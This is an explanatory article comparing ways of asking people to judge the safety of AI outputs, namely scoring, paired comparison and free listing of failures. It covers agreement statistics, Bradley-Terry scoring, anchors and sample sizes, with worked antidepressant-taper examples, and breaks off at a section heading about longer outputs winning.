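# Asking people to judge the safety of AI outputs: paired comparison and open-ended failure listing

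## Three ways to ask a reviewer whether an AI output is safe

Developers of AI systems depend on people, called reviewers here, to judge whether the systems' outputs are safe. An output can be a chat reply, a plan, a piece of code or the record of what an AI agent did. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues trace these judgements from the selection of training data to the auditing of AI systems, and call their cognitive and social properties "strikingly under-examined". The choice of what to ask the reviewer deserves more examination.

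In an invented but ordinary case, a user who has taken an antidepressant for two years and feels well asks an AI system how to stop. The system replies that many people stop without trouble, suggests taking half the dose for two weeks and then none, and advises the user to mention the change at their next doctor's appointment. A reviewer could be asked any of three questions about this reply.

**Score.** The reviewer is asked, "How safe is this reply, on its own?" and answers with a grade, or just "safe" or "unsafe". *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes a test from an industry consortium. The test's guidelines for annotators define an unsafe response as one that "creates or increases the risk of harm" or makes the harm more severe. A response with any unsafe part counts as unsafe, but one that is merely not clearly safe does not. Some people need far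 longer than two weeks to come off an antidepressant, so a strict reviewer would probably mark this reply unsafe.

In a **paired comparison**, the reviewer sees a second reply beside the original and chooses the safer one. Here, the second reply only tells the user not to change the dose before speaking to the prescriber, and most reviewers would pick it.

In **failure listing**, the reviewer writes freely about how a reply could go wrong. For example, the reviewer might write that withdrawal symptoms could start in week three and the user could mistake them for a relapse, that the tablet is slow-release and cutting it in half would release the drug too fast, and that the next appointment is eight months away. The cautious reply could also go wrong, because a user who cannot get an appointment may lose patience and stop the drug overnight. The paired comparison would not have revealed that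 risk.

### What each answer is for

Paired comparisons are mostly used for training. A developer collects thousands of choices, converts them into numerical scores with a statistical model, and trains a reward model, which is a second AI model that predicts which output people would pick. The main system learns from those predictions. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists comparisons among the kinds of feedback that shape reward models most directly. It puts written comments in the same group, but as descriptions of a single output.

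A ranking is enough for training, which only has to push the system towards the better of two replies. It is not enough for deciding whether to release a system, because a reply can win a comparison and still be dangerous, or lose one and be safe. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 26,804 comparisons of AI answers to medical questions, made by more than 700 clinicians. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2, with −1 or below marking a clinically meaningful failure. The system they preferred most failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, and the runner-up in 7.2%. The preference ranking alone could not have revealed the 18.0% failure rate. The clinicians did not judge every system on the same cases, so these figures do not show which system is more dangerous.

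Deciding whether to release an AI system requires a score and a limit to compare it with. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI systems handle risks to children. A panel of 30 parents marked replies acceptable or unacceptable, and the researchers used such labels to tune automated judges. The failure rate, or share of unacceptable replies, ranged from 2% to 58% across seven systems. A developer can compare such a rate with a limit but must still decide where to set that limit. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that engineers in older safety fields set it as a target probability of dangerous failure. By contrast, 79% of the 210 AI safety benchmarks they reviewed rely on pass/fail proportions, and only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, so a mildly careless reply often counts the same as a lethal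 one.

Failure listing is meant to find hazards that nobody has written a test for, and the same review suggests that the field badly needs it. Yu and colleagues sorted the benchmarks by the kind of risk each one covers, and classed 170 as tests of known risks with known triggers and only 2 as searches for wholly unforeseen behaviour. A reviewer who is scoring or comparing outputs may also notice something new, but the score or choice won't record what it was unless the form has a box for comments.

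### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent judgements are, either between reviewers or when the same reviewer judges again later. Validity is how well judgements measure what they are meant to measure, which here is actual safety. Highly reliable judgements are not necessarily valid.

Suppose five reviewers compare two replies to the antidepressant question. One reply is a neat week-by-week table with a schedule that is much too fast, and the other is two plain sentences sending the user to the prescriber. All five choose the table, and they choose it again a month later. They are consistently wrong, and adding fifty similar reviewers would only make the wrong answer look more certain. *Cognitive Science*, from the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, treats this kind of systematic error as a central problem. It lists limited attention,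 cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the sources, and gives the example of judges who cannot tell from reading a piece of code whether it will run.

Elhassan and colleagues measured this gap by comparing 5,162 choices by clinicians with the same clinicians' harmlessness scores. In 46.0% of the choices, the chosen answer scored no higher than the rejected one. Most of these were ties, which made up 42.0% of all choices, and only 4.0% of choices went to the lower-scoring answer. When clinicians scored the two answers differently, they chose the more harmless one about 93% of the time. Clinicians were asked for the better answer, not the safer one, so when the two answers tied on harmlessness, they had to choose on other grounds.

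It is debatable what that something else was. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did (pseudo-R², a measure of fit, was 0.588 against 0.551). Elhassan and colleagues class all three as surface features. Calling completeness a surface feature seems harsh, since a missing warning in medical advice is a safety fault.

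The result of a comparison also depends on who is on the panel. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), eye doctors compared case write-ups by AMIE, a medical AI system, with reference write-ups by the doctors who had authored the cases. Consultants, the most senior grade, chose AMIE's version in 36% of comparisons, while residents, the most junior, chose it in 67%. A panel of only consultants would therefore have favored the human write-ups, and a panel of only residents would have favored AMIE's. The same doctors also scored the write-ups, and this task showed a clearer difference. Overall preference was nearly even, at 52.7% for AMIE, but AMIE scored higher on all five criteria. For example, 88.7% of its write-ups proposed appropriate investigations, compared with 56.0% of the human ones.

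Sometimes reviewers' judgements can only be checked against other people's judgements. For TASTE, a set of 92 paired comparisons of AI safety research proposals published in August 2026, Anthropic used agreement with experienced researchers as the standard because a proposal's true merit is not known. It estimated that researchers agree with the set's labels 77% of the time. This may be the best standard available for research plans, but if the whole profession shares a bias, answers that reflect it would be counted as correct.

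### When 99.5% agreement is worth nothing

Raw agreement, the share of items on which two reviewers give the same answer, misleads badly when nearly every output is fine. Two reviewers who wave everything through agree 100% of the time. Chance-corrected agreement takes out the part that guesswork would produce. The usual statistic for two reviewers is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each reviewer assigned labels at random while keeping their own totals of "safe" and "unsafe". Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is no better than chance, and negative when it is worse than chance.

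If two reviewers each read the same 1,000 outputs and each flag 10 as unsafe, the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.9802. How their actual agreement compares with chance depends on how many outputs they both flagged.

| Outputs flagged by both | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0% | −0.01 |
| 5 | 99.0% | 0.49 |
| 9 | 99.8% | 0.90 |
| 10 | 100.0% | 1.00 |

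Raw agreement barely moves between reviewers who share no idea of what is unsafe and reviewers who share it completely.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) is a benchmark of whether AI assistants know when to apply a remembered user preference. Two annotators checked 200 of its items for quality rather than safety, but kappa is calculated the same way for both. On one question, one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. Observed and expected agreement were both 99.5%, so kappa was 0. On another question, with 400 judgements, one annotator rejected three items and the other rejected six, with no overlap. Agreement was 97.75% and kappa was −0.010. Where the two possible answers were about equally common, the same annotators reached 99.25% agreement and a kappa of 0.985.

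One rejection in 200 is too little to show whether two annotators recognise the same faults, so the kappa of 0 does not measure how well they judged. If both had rejected that item, kappa would have been 1.

In *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023), three trained annotators labelled 3,000 AI replies to prompts about harmful subjects. All three agreed on 92% of replies, well below 99.5%, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two reviewers, was 0.83. That kappa is far better evidence of a common standard, though the standard came partly from the researchers, who told the annotators to apply written guidelines and leave their own opinions out. The parents in the CAREBench study gave their own views, with no policy to follow. When a second parent re-judged 30 prompts, agreement was 78.0% and kappa was 0.525.

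Neither kappa carries over to routine monitoring of a system in use. AISI notes that an auditor in this setting may see outputs that are nearly all fine, which makes it hard to stay attentive and to measure agreement. Reliability reports for this setting should give the number of outputs each reviewer flagged and how many they flagged in common. Planting known failures among the outputs helps by making unsafe cases less rare.

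### Different tasks, different measures

The main measures for paired comparisons are agreement between reviewers and retest stability, which is the share of judgements a reviewer repeats on seeing the same pair again. Rare events cause less trouble in this format because, if the two outputs swap sides at random, each side should win about half the time, and chance agreement stays near 50% however few outputs are unsafe.

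Even so, raw disagreement rates for comparisons and scores are not directly comparable. The CAREBench parents disagreed on 29.2% of 120 comparisons and 22.0% of the acceptable-or-not judgements, but the comparison offered three answers (one reply, the other, or a tie) and the score only two, so the parents were less likely to agree by luck on the comparisons. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues do not report a kappa for the comparisons. It would be about 0.56 if the parents used all three answers equally often, and about 0.47 if the only ties were those that appear in the disagreements. The score's kappa was 0.525, which falls between these two estimates.

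Lists need a different measure of agreement. Suppose two reviewers of the antidepressant reply each name five hazards and have two in common. Together they have named eight different hazards, so their overlap is two in eight, or 0.25. Agreement of 25% would be very poor on a comparison, but it is decent for finding hazards, because the two reviewers found eight where one would have found five. Lu and colleagues used this kind of measure, the Jaccard overlap, when their annotators ticked every acceptable reply out of four. The ticked sets were identical in 62.0% of cases, and the mean overlap was 0.771. We should expect lower figures for free text, because reviewers aren't choosing from a fixed set of options.

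For lists, coverage (the share of all real failures that a set of reviewers has found) matters more than agreement. Nobody knows the full number of real failures, so coverage has to be estimated. High overlap between lists can be a bad sign. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) compared participants who listed possible harms directly with others who first worked with stories about the technology. Three of 17 harm types (damage to health, loss of a service, breach of privacy) made up 79% of what the direct group reported. Participants who read and discussed stories spread their answers much more widely, and only they raised political and civic harms, for instance. Shannon entropy, a measure of spread that would peak at about 4.1 for 17 equally common types, was 2.3 for the direct group and 3.7 for the group that read and discussed stories.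 A researcher who graded these lists by how much people agreed would have favoured the narrower ones. However, a wider spread doesn't show that the listed harms are realistic, because entropy counts far-fetched harms the same way as likely ones.

Reviewers' answers can also match closely yet leave out the same failures. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 people in the United States short scenarios in which a fictional chatbot went wrong. Participants widely recognised failures visible in the output, such as made-up facts, but were often unaware of failures that arose earlier, such as a developer collecting data improperly.

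Which task is more reliable depends on the decision the results will inform. A team choosing between two versions of a system wants another set of reviewers to pick the same winner. A team deciding whether to release a system needs reviewers to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable in the same place. A team searching for unknown hazards can accept lists that hardly overlap, provided the combined list misses few hazards.

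### No direct test exists

No published experiment appears to have tested paired comparison against failure listing for judging the safety of AI outputs. The clinicians' and the parents' studies combined comparison with scoring. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) combined scoring with free text, using 29,347 replies that 1,396 people had rated. Ratings were associated with reply length and formatting at least as strongly as with text measures of the qualities the survey had asked about, such as factuality and safety. People who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their ratings, so the comments did carry information. However, this feedback was about what people liked, and no one had asked them to foresee harm.

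The closest thing to a direct test is a translation study. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge machine translations of news in three ways: marking every error in one translation, marking errors in two translations side by side, and picking the better of two. The same three translators judged each text under all three methods. Song and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance agreement.

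| Method | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors, one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Picking the better of two | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| Marking errors, two side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |

Agreement was low throughout. Picking the better translation beat marking errors in one translation at a time by only 0.020 and 0.005. Marking errors with both translations in view did best, with a clear lead for German. The researchers collected the single-translation marks in 2023 and the rest in 2024, so some of the difference may come from the translators' extra year of practice.

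A more serious obstacle to applying the result to failure listing is how Song and colleagues computed alpha. They turned the error marks into scores and measured whether translators agreed on which translation scored higher. Even for the error-marking methods, then, the table shows agreement on ranking, not how complete each translator's list of errors was. The task also differs from failure listing because translators have a source text that largely settles what is wrong, while a reviewer of the antidepressant reply has to imagine the patient instead.

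## Setting up paired comparisons and turning choices into scores

Setting up a paired comparison requires deciding what question to ask, which answers to allow, which output goes on the left, which outputs to pair, and how many judgements to collect. The question and the allowed answers deserve the most care because later calculations can't correct for a poor choice of either.

### What to ask

A reviewer may choose one response as better overall and the other as safer. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and explains the legal risks, and the other answers in full. The full answer is more helpful, but the refusal is safer. If reviewers are asked only which response is better, nobody can tell from their choice how they weighed helpfulness against safety. *Safe RLHF* and the dataset *BeaverTails* (2023) therefore collect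 separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Asking people to pick the safer output favours useless outputs. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) audited a well-known set of comparisons in which crowdworkers had picked the less harmful of two responses, and labelled about 4,200 of the winners. The labelling needed one category for responses that were harmless only because the model had failed to do anything, and another for winners that were still harmful. A developer who cares about usefulness should ask about it in a second question.

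"Safer" also needs a definition. The annotator guidelines in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) cover physical, emotional, psychological and social harm. They list five points to check, including privacy and stereotypes, and instruct annotators to pick the response that violates them least. The points are not weighted, so each annotator has to decide how much a privacy violation matters relative to a violent suggestion.

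### Ties and "both unsafe"

Many forms let the reviewer answer "tie", and people differ a lot in how readily they use it. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro had six people compare 120 pairs of AI answers for quality, and excluded one who agreed less with the rest. In 63% of the disagreements among the other five, one person answered "tie" and another picked a side. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.47 with ties included. When two annotators both picked a side, their mean kappa was 0.68, but this somewhat overstates their agreement because people tend to pick a side on the easier pairs.

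Ties are most common where the outputs are close. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed AI models. The median tie rate was 11.4% across model pairs with many votes, and 21.1% across those where the winner took at most 60% of the decisive votes.

The standard statistical models handle only wins and losses, so analysts commonly either drop ties or count each one as half a win for each side. Suppose ten reviewers compare two outputs, four call the first one safer, one calls the second safer, and five say "tie". Dropping the ties gives the first output a win rate of 80%, and splitting them gives 65%. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) also uses a third option, the Davidson model, which includes a term for ties.

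"Both unsafe" is a different answer from "tie". *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that statisticians developed tie models for near-equal competitors. Two unsafe outputs can be far from equal. For example, one might recommend a crash diet and the other a fatal dose. If the form has only a tie button, some reviewers will press it to mean "equal" and others to mean "I would release neither".

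A separate button for rejecting both answers helps only if the analyst counts its votes differently from ties. Chatbot Arena has a "both are bad" button, which received 17.0% of the 1.8 million votes that Chen, Zheng and Zhu examined in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). Ordinary ties received 18.7%. When Chen and colleagues computed ratings for the models, they counted both kinds of vote as half a win for each side, so rejecting both answers had the same effect as declaring a draw between two excellent ones. Some evidence suggests that this treatment distorts ratings. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that ignoring draws when updating ratings made predictions of later votes 1–3% more accurate, on three datasets where draws were 30–40% of the comparisons.

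The cleanest design, which Chen and colleagues recommend, asks the reviewer to choose one of the two outputs and then to judge separately whether each is acceptable. If the outputs are nearly equal, the forced choices of many reviewers will split close to 50:50, as they should.

### Left and right

Some judges favour an output because of its position on the screen. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) showed four AI judges 1,200 pairs of summaries each, in both orders, and allowed no ties. The judges picked the same position both times, and so reversed their verdict, on 24% to 53% of the pairs. The rate could be quite different for people judging safety.

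A judge can also reverse its choice when the order stays the same. Casu and colleagues repeated some comparisons with nothing changed, and one AI judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 116 of 438. A test that swaps the order to check reviewers should therefore also repeat some pairs in their original order.

Researchers usually shuffle the order for each reviewer, so that a preference for the output on the left adds noise without favouring any particular output. They can also estimate the effect of display order. *DIAL* (2026) notes that the Bradley-Terry model, described below, can include a term for it, much as sports statisticians add one for home advantage.

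### From choices to scores

The simplest way to rank outputs is to count how often each was judged safer, but this favors outputs that were compared with less safe ones. The two standard models avoid this by using all the choices together to estimate a fitted score for each output. Here a higher fitted score means a safer output.

The older model is Louis Thurstone's, from 1927. It assumes that a reviewer perceives the gap between two outputs with some random error:

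P(i beats j) = Φ((sᵢ − sⱼ) / σ)

P(i beats j) is the probability that a reviewer judges output i safer than output j, and sᵢ and sⱼ are their fitted scores. σ is the standard deviation of the error, so reviewers' choices are less predictable when σ is larger. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the score gap sᵢ − sⱼ, measured in units of σ, into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of one σ gives 84%.

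Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's model, from 1952, uses a slightly different curve:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

The constant e is about 2.718, and the other symbols mean the same as before. The model needs no σ because the size of the error sets the unit of the scores. Rearranged, the formula becomes

ln(P / (1 − P)) = sᵢ − sⱼ

where P is short for P(i beats j) and ln is the natural logarithm. The left-hand side is called the log-odds. For a single pair, it is the logarithm of wins divided by losses.

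Three replies to the user who wants to stop an antidepressant give different timelines. Reply A suggests tapering over three months, B suggests tapering over two weeks, and C says to stop tomorrow. None of them mentions the prescriber. Reviewers judge A safer than B in 8 of 10 comparisons, and B safer than C in 7 of 10. The log-odds are ln(8/2) = 1.39 and ln(7/3) = 0.85, and their unrounded values add up to 2.23. The model therefore predicts that A would beat C in 1 / (1 + e^−2.23), or about 90%, of comparisons, even though no reviewer has compared the two directly. Thurstone's model predicts 91%, and the choice between the two models seldom matters much.

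The gap between two outputs' fitted scores measures how consistently reviewers prefer one to the other, which is easy to mistake for a measure of harm. An output with a small but obvious fault may lose to output A every time, while one with a lethal fault that is hard to spot may lose only 6 times in 10 and end up with a score close to A's. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) argues that fitted scores do capture the size of differences, and cites an experiment in which they tracked direct ratings of quality better than vote counts did. That is a good reason to prefer fitted scores to vote counts, but people giving direct ratings can overlook the same lethal fault that they miss in comparisons.

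### Finding the line between acceptable and unacceptable

Both models use only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of the predicted choices. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) describes this as the lack of an absolute zero point. Analysts usually fix the scores by convention, for instance by setting one output to zero, but this doesn't show how safe any output is. Replies A, B and C could produce the same 20 judgements whether all three were harmless or all three were dangerous.

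A developer who has only a ranking may pick the best of a bad set. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, had an AI system write several candidate texts and used a model trained on comparisons to choose one. The number of unacceptable texts accepted more than doubled as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32. The experiment used film-review text and did not test safety, but the same could happen with any ranking that lacks a minimum standard.

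One fix is to ask a separate yes/no question about whether each output is acceptable. Rho and Lee use a similar method, adding a single option to reject every candidate. Their model sets the score of that option to zero, so a positive score means that reviewers would choose the output more often than they would reject everything. The single option is quicker to answer but gives the analyst less information. If five reviewers choose A, one chooses B and four reject both, B gets a score of ln(1/4) = −1.39 and counts as unacceptable. Yet the five who chose A may have thought B was acceptable too, and separate yes/no questions about A and B would have shown whether they did.

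The weakness of yes/no questions is that people's standards change. Chen and colleagues followed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of AI models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the overall average was 17.1%. The share also rose among returning voters, so a change in who was voting cannot be the whole explanation. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share fell during 2023, when votes were few, but showed no trend in 2024, so the ranking was steadier than the standard, though not perfectly steady. Voters may have raised their standards or become better at noticing faults, which would be welcome in a safety review, but we cannot tell which from the votes.

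The other fix is to include an anchor output, whose acceptability the developer has settled in advance. Suppose a panel of doctors has agreed that a fourth reply, which refers the user to the prescriber but omits the withdrawal symptoms, is barely acceptable. Reviewers judge this anchor safer than A in 6 of 10 comparisons. The log-odds are ln(6/4) = 0.41, so A scores 0.41 below the minimum acceptable level.

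| Output | Score with C set to 0 | Same scores plus 10 | Score with the anchor set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 2.64 | 12.64 | 0 |
| A (three months) | 2.23 | 12.23 | −0.41 |
| B (two weeks) | 0.85 | 10.85 | −1.79 |
| C (stop tomorrow) | 0 | 10 | −2.64 |

All three columns predict the same choices. Only the last one shows that A, the safest of the three replies, still falls short.

An anchor lets experts make the hard decision once and take their time over it. If they get it wrong, the mistake affects every output compared with that anchor, so using several anchors is safer than using one. Anchors can also correct for changes in people's standards over time. Chen and colleagues estimated each month's shift from other models that hadn't changed. Subtracting that shift reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. They suggest that fixed prompts with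 fixed answers would be an even stricter reference. Developers should also keep the uncorrected figures, because the public's standards sometimes rise for good reason.

### Which pairs to show

Every output must connect to every other through some chain of comparisons. If reviewers compare chat replies only with chat replies, and code only with code, the analyst could add 10 to all the code scores without changing any prediction, so nobody could tell from the scores whether the code is safer than the replies. For the same reason, an anchor is useful only for outputs that connect to it.

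Even when comparisons connect all the outputs, the scores may not be usable. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, explain that an output that wins every comparison gets an infinite score, because raising its score always improves the fit. Scores are finite only if, for every way of splitting the outputs into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Analysts often avoid infinite scores by adding a penalty that pulls scores towards zero, but the score of an output that always loses then depends partly on the penalty strength they choose.

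The layout of the pairs also affects how many judgements the study needs. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) shows how the squared error grows with the number of outputs, d, for a fixed number of judgements. If reviewers compare every pair, or every output with one central output, the error grows as d². If the pairs form a chain or a ring, it grows at least as fast as d³, because errors build up along the route between distant outputs.

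For small sets, comparing only neighbours in a ring is a minor disadvantage over comparing every pair. Casu and colleagues arranged six answers in a ring and compared each with its two neighbours, which took 6 pairs instead of 15. When the outputs are close in quality, a ring of six needs about 1.4 times as many judgements as comparing every pair for the same accuracy. A ring of 100 would need about 17 times as many.

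An anchor is a natural choice for the central output. When outputs are close in safety, comparing each one with the anchor places it relative to the bar as accurately as spreading the same number of judgements over every pair, but is only half as efficient for ranking the outputs against each other. Reviewers will also see the anchor repeatedly and may start to recognise it, which is another reason to use several anchors.

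### How many judgements per pair

Lee gives a rule of thumb for the number of decisive judgements, n, needed to show that one side really is preferred:

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Here δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%. The constant 2.63 corresponds to a 5% risk of declaring a winner when there is none and a 90% chance of detecting a real preference.

| True win rate | δ | Judgements needed |
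|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.30 | about 30 |
| 70% | 0.20 | about 66 |
| 60% | 0.10 | about 263 |
| 55% | 0.05 | about 1,050 |

Ten judgements per pair, as in the antidepressant example, are therefore far too few. The prediction that A beats C about 90% of the time has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 54% to 99%. A's position relative to the anchor could be anywhere from 1.7 below the bar to 0.9 above it, so the team could not yet reject A.

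Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgements to estimate δ. If the pilot win rate is within about five points of even, the full study would need around a thousand judgements. A team that cannot collect that many should report that its study was too small, since finding no clear winner doesn't show that two outputs are equally safe.

The rule also assumes that judgements are independent. This was nearly true of the Chatbot Arena votes that Lee studied, since almost every vote on a pair of models concerned a new prompt. The assumption is less likely to hold for a panel that judges the same few outputs many times. By Lee's formula for correlated judgements, if every pair of judgements has a correlation of 0.01, even an unlimited number of them is no more informative than 100 independent ones. When judgements are correlated, recruiting more reviewers and using more varied prompts helps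 more than asking the same people again.

### One scale for several kinds of harm

Suppose the AI system can also write to the user's calendar. Reply D recommends a dangerous taper. Reply E gives sound advice but adds "antidepressant withdrawal" to a calendar that the user's colleagues can see. Ten reviewers compare the replies, and five choose each. D and E get the same fitted score, as would two identical replies that were only mildly careless. The scores don't show that one reply could injure the user while the other has exposed a medical secret, or that the two faults need different fixes. They also don't show the split in the panel, where five reviewers may have put health first and five privacy.

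With three outputs, a single scale can fail to represent reviewers' choices. A third reply, F, might flatter the user into relying on the system instead of a doctor. If a third of reviewers rank the replies D, E, F from safest to least safe, a third rank them E, F, D, and a third F, D, E, then D beats E, E beats F and F beats D, each by two to one. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. As Fang and colleagues note, no set of scores can reproduce a cycle like this. Ten outputs have 45 pairwise win rates, which the model describes with only 9 free numbers.

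*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found milder failures in real votes when it tested corrections to the plain Bradley-Terry model on Chatbot Arena data. The corrections improved vote predictions 4 to 20 times as much for comparisons between closely related AI models as they did overall. A team choosing between two versions of the same system should therefore have reviewers compare them directly rather than rely on how each version did against other systems.

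Statisticians can fit models that assume several hidden groups of reviewers, each with its own scores. Fang and colleagues call these models notoriously hard to analyse, and the choices alone are often not enough to identify the groups. It is much easier to ask reviewers which kind of harm decided their choice, or to run a separate comparison for each kind. Each kind then needs its own anchor, because a reply with excellent medical advice should still fail if it reveals the user's diagnosis.

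## How reliable paired comparisons are next to scores

Reviewers could score outputs directly, so fitting scores to their paired choices is worth the extra work only if people compare more reliably than they score. Most researchers who have tried both formats find that people do, though by a smaller margin than the best-known figures suggest. Very few of these researchers asked people to judge safety.

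### Seven tasks with numbers for answers

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Shah, Parekh and colleagues ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They randomly assigned the 100 participants in each experiment to two groups. One group gave a number for every item, such as the share of a box that a circle filled. The other group saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the larger number from each pair.

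To compare the written numbers with the paired choices, the researchers turned the numbers into choices too. If a participant estimated one circle at 30% of its box and the next at 40%, that counted as choosing the second. Equal numbers counted as half an error.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Time to compare | Time to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle areas | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
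| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Spelling mistakes in paragraphs | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

The times are medians for the whole task. Search results and taglines have no correct answer, so the "errors" in those two rows are disagreements between participants.

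Comparing was faster and had a lower error rate than scoring in all seven tasks, even though scores also put the items in order. Comparing seems to be a separate mental act, with errors of its own. Shah and colleagues suggest that people do not compare two things by scoring each one and checking which number is larger.

Of the seven tasks, the spelling task is the closest to reviewing an AI output, since participants had to read a text and find its faults. Comparing also did worst on this task, with a 40% error rate, when guessing would have given 50%. Participants who compared spent 144 seconds on eight paragraphs, while those who counted mistakes spent 525, so the first group may have skimmed. A reviewer who can answer without reading closely will finish sooner but could miss a single wrong dose in a long reply.

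### When fewer errors make up for less information

A choice has two possible values, while a score from 0 to 100 has about a hundred. Comparisons can therefore be less noisy and still tell the analyst less. Shah and colleagues worked out how the two effects trade off. In their model, a score is the item's true quality plus a random error with standard deviation σₛ, and a comparison follows Thurstone's model with an error of σₚ. Suppose n judgements, a large number, cover d items evenly. The average squared error per item, for the best possible method in the worst case, is then

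scores: dσₛ² / n

comparisons: between 0.0008q × dσₚ² / n and (5 / q²) × dσₚ² / n

q is the chance that the better item wins multiplied by the chance that it loses, for the two most unequal items the model allows.

Both errors shrink at the same rate as n grows and rise at the same rate as d grows, so neither number affects which format is better. Comparisons are better only if σₚ is low enough relative to σₛ to make up for the information they lack. But if σₚ is so low that the better item always wins, q is close to zero and the upper limit on the error becomes very large, because choices that never vary show the order of the items but little about the gaps between them.

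The limits are too far apart to give a team a usable threshold. Since q cannot exceed 0.25, the theorem guarantees better results from comparisons only when σₛ² is more than 80 times σₚ², and from scores only when σₚ² is more than 5,000 times σₛ². Most real tasks presumably fall between these limits. Shah and colleagues advise running a small pilot in both formats, on items with known answers, to measure the noise directly.

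For three of their own tasks, they also repeatedly drew five participants from each format, fitted the matching model and measured the squared error of its estimates. Comparisons gave about half the error of scores for city distances (0.168 against 0.330) and slightly less for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). The two formats did about the same for spelling mistakes (0.358 and 0.350). Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks.

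*To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) also reports higher agreement for comparisons than for ratings, in a study of how human-like computer-animated gestures looked. Chance-corrected agreement was low for both, at 0.23 for comparisons and 0.14 for ratings. Participants finished each page of comparisons about 6 seconds sooner than each page of ratings.

### Lawyers, quality and length

Unlike the area of a circle, the quality of a legal memo has no true value, so in *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) created the quality differences themselves. They took 30 tasks from commercial legal practice, such as drafting questions for a first client interview, and instructed an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to produce "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" work on each, with 50 versions at every level. The instructions covered six qualities, including precision, completeness and depth of analysis.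 A format did well if lawyers using it put the three levels in the intended order.

The 51 lawyers had a median of 10 years' experience. Each lawyer alternated between two formats from task to task. In one, the lawyer scored three outputs, one from each level, against a list of criteria that legal experts had written for that task. In the other, the lawyer compared three outputs in pairs. No lawyer used both formats on the same task.

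| | Comparisons | Criteria-based scores |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Chance would give 50% in the first row, where the gap between the two methods is 12.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 18.6). The gap looks much larger in the second row because Yang and colleagues first pooled all the lawyers' judgements on each task. Each task had about 17 comparisons for every pair of levels. A two-to-one tendency will usually produce a majority among 17 votes, while a 54-to-46 tendency often won't.

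The lists of criteria were part of the problem. When the researchers compared outputs from different levels one criterion at a time, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against these particular lists than against scoring in general. None of the lawyers gave an overall grade, say from 1 to 5, which might have worked better or worse.

The experiment also provides little evidence about reliability in the strict sense, because two lawyers seldom saw the same output. Two lawyers scored the same output 206 times, with agreement of 0.442, but only three comparisons overlapped. The best available figure for comparisons is 66.2%, which is how often a lawyer sided with the majority of colleagues who judged the same task and the same two levels, but mostly different versions.

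#### The longer output usually won

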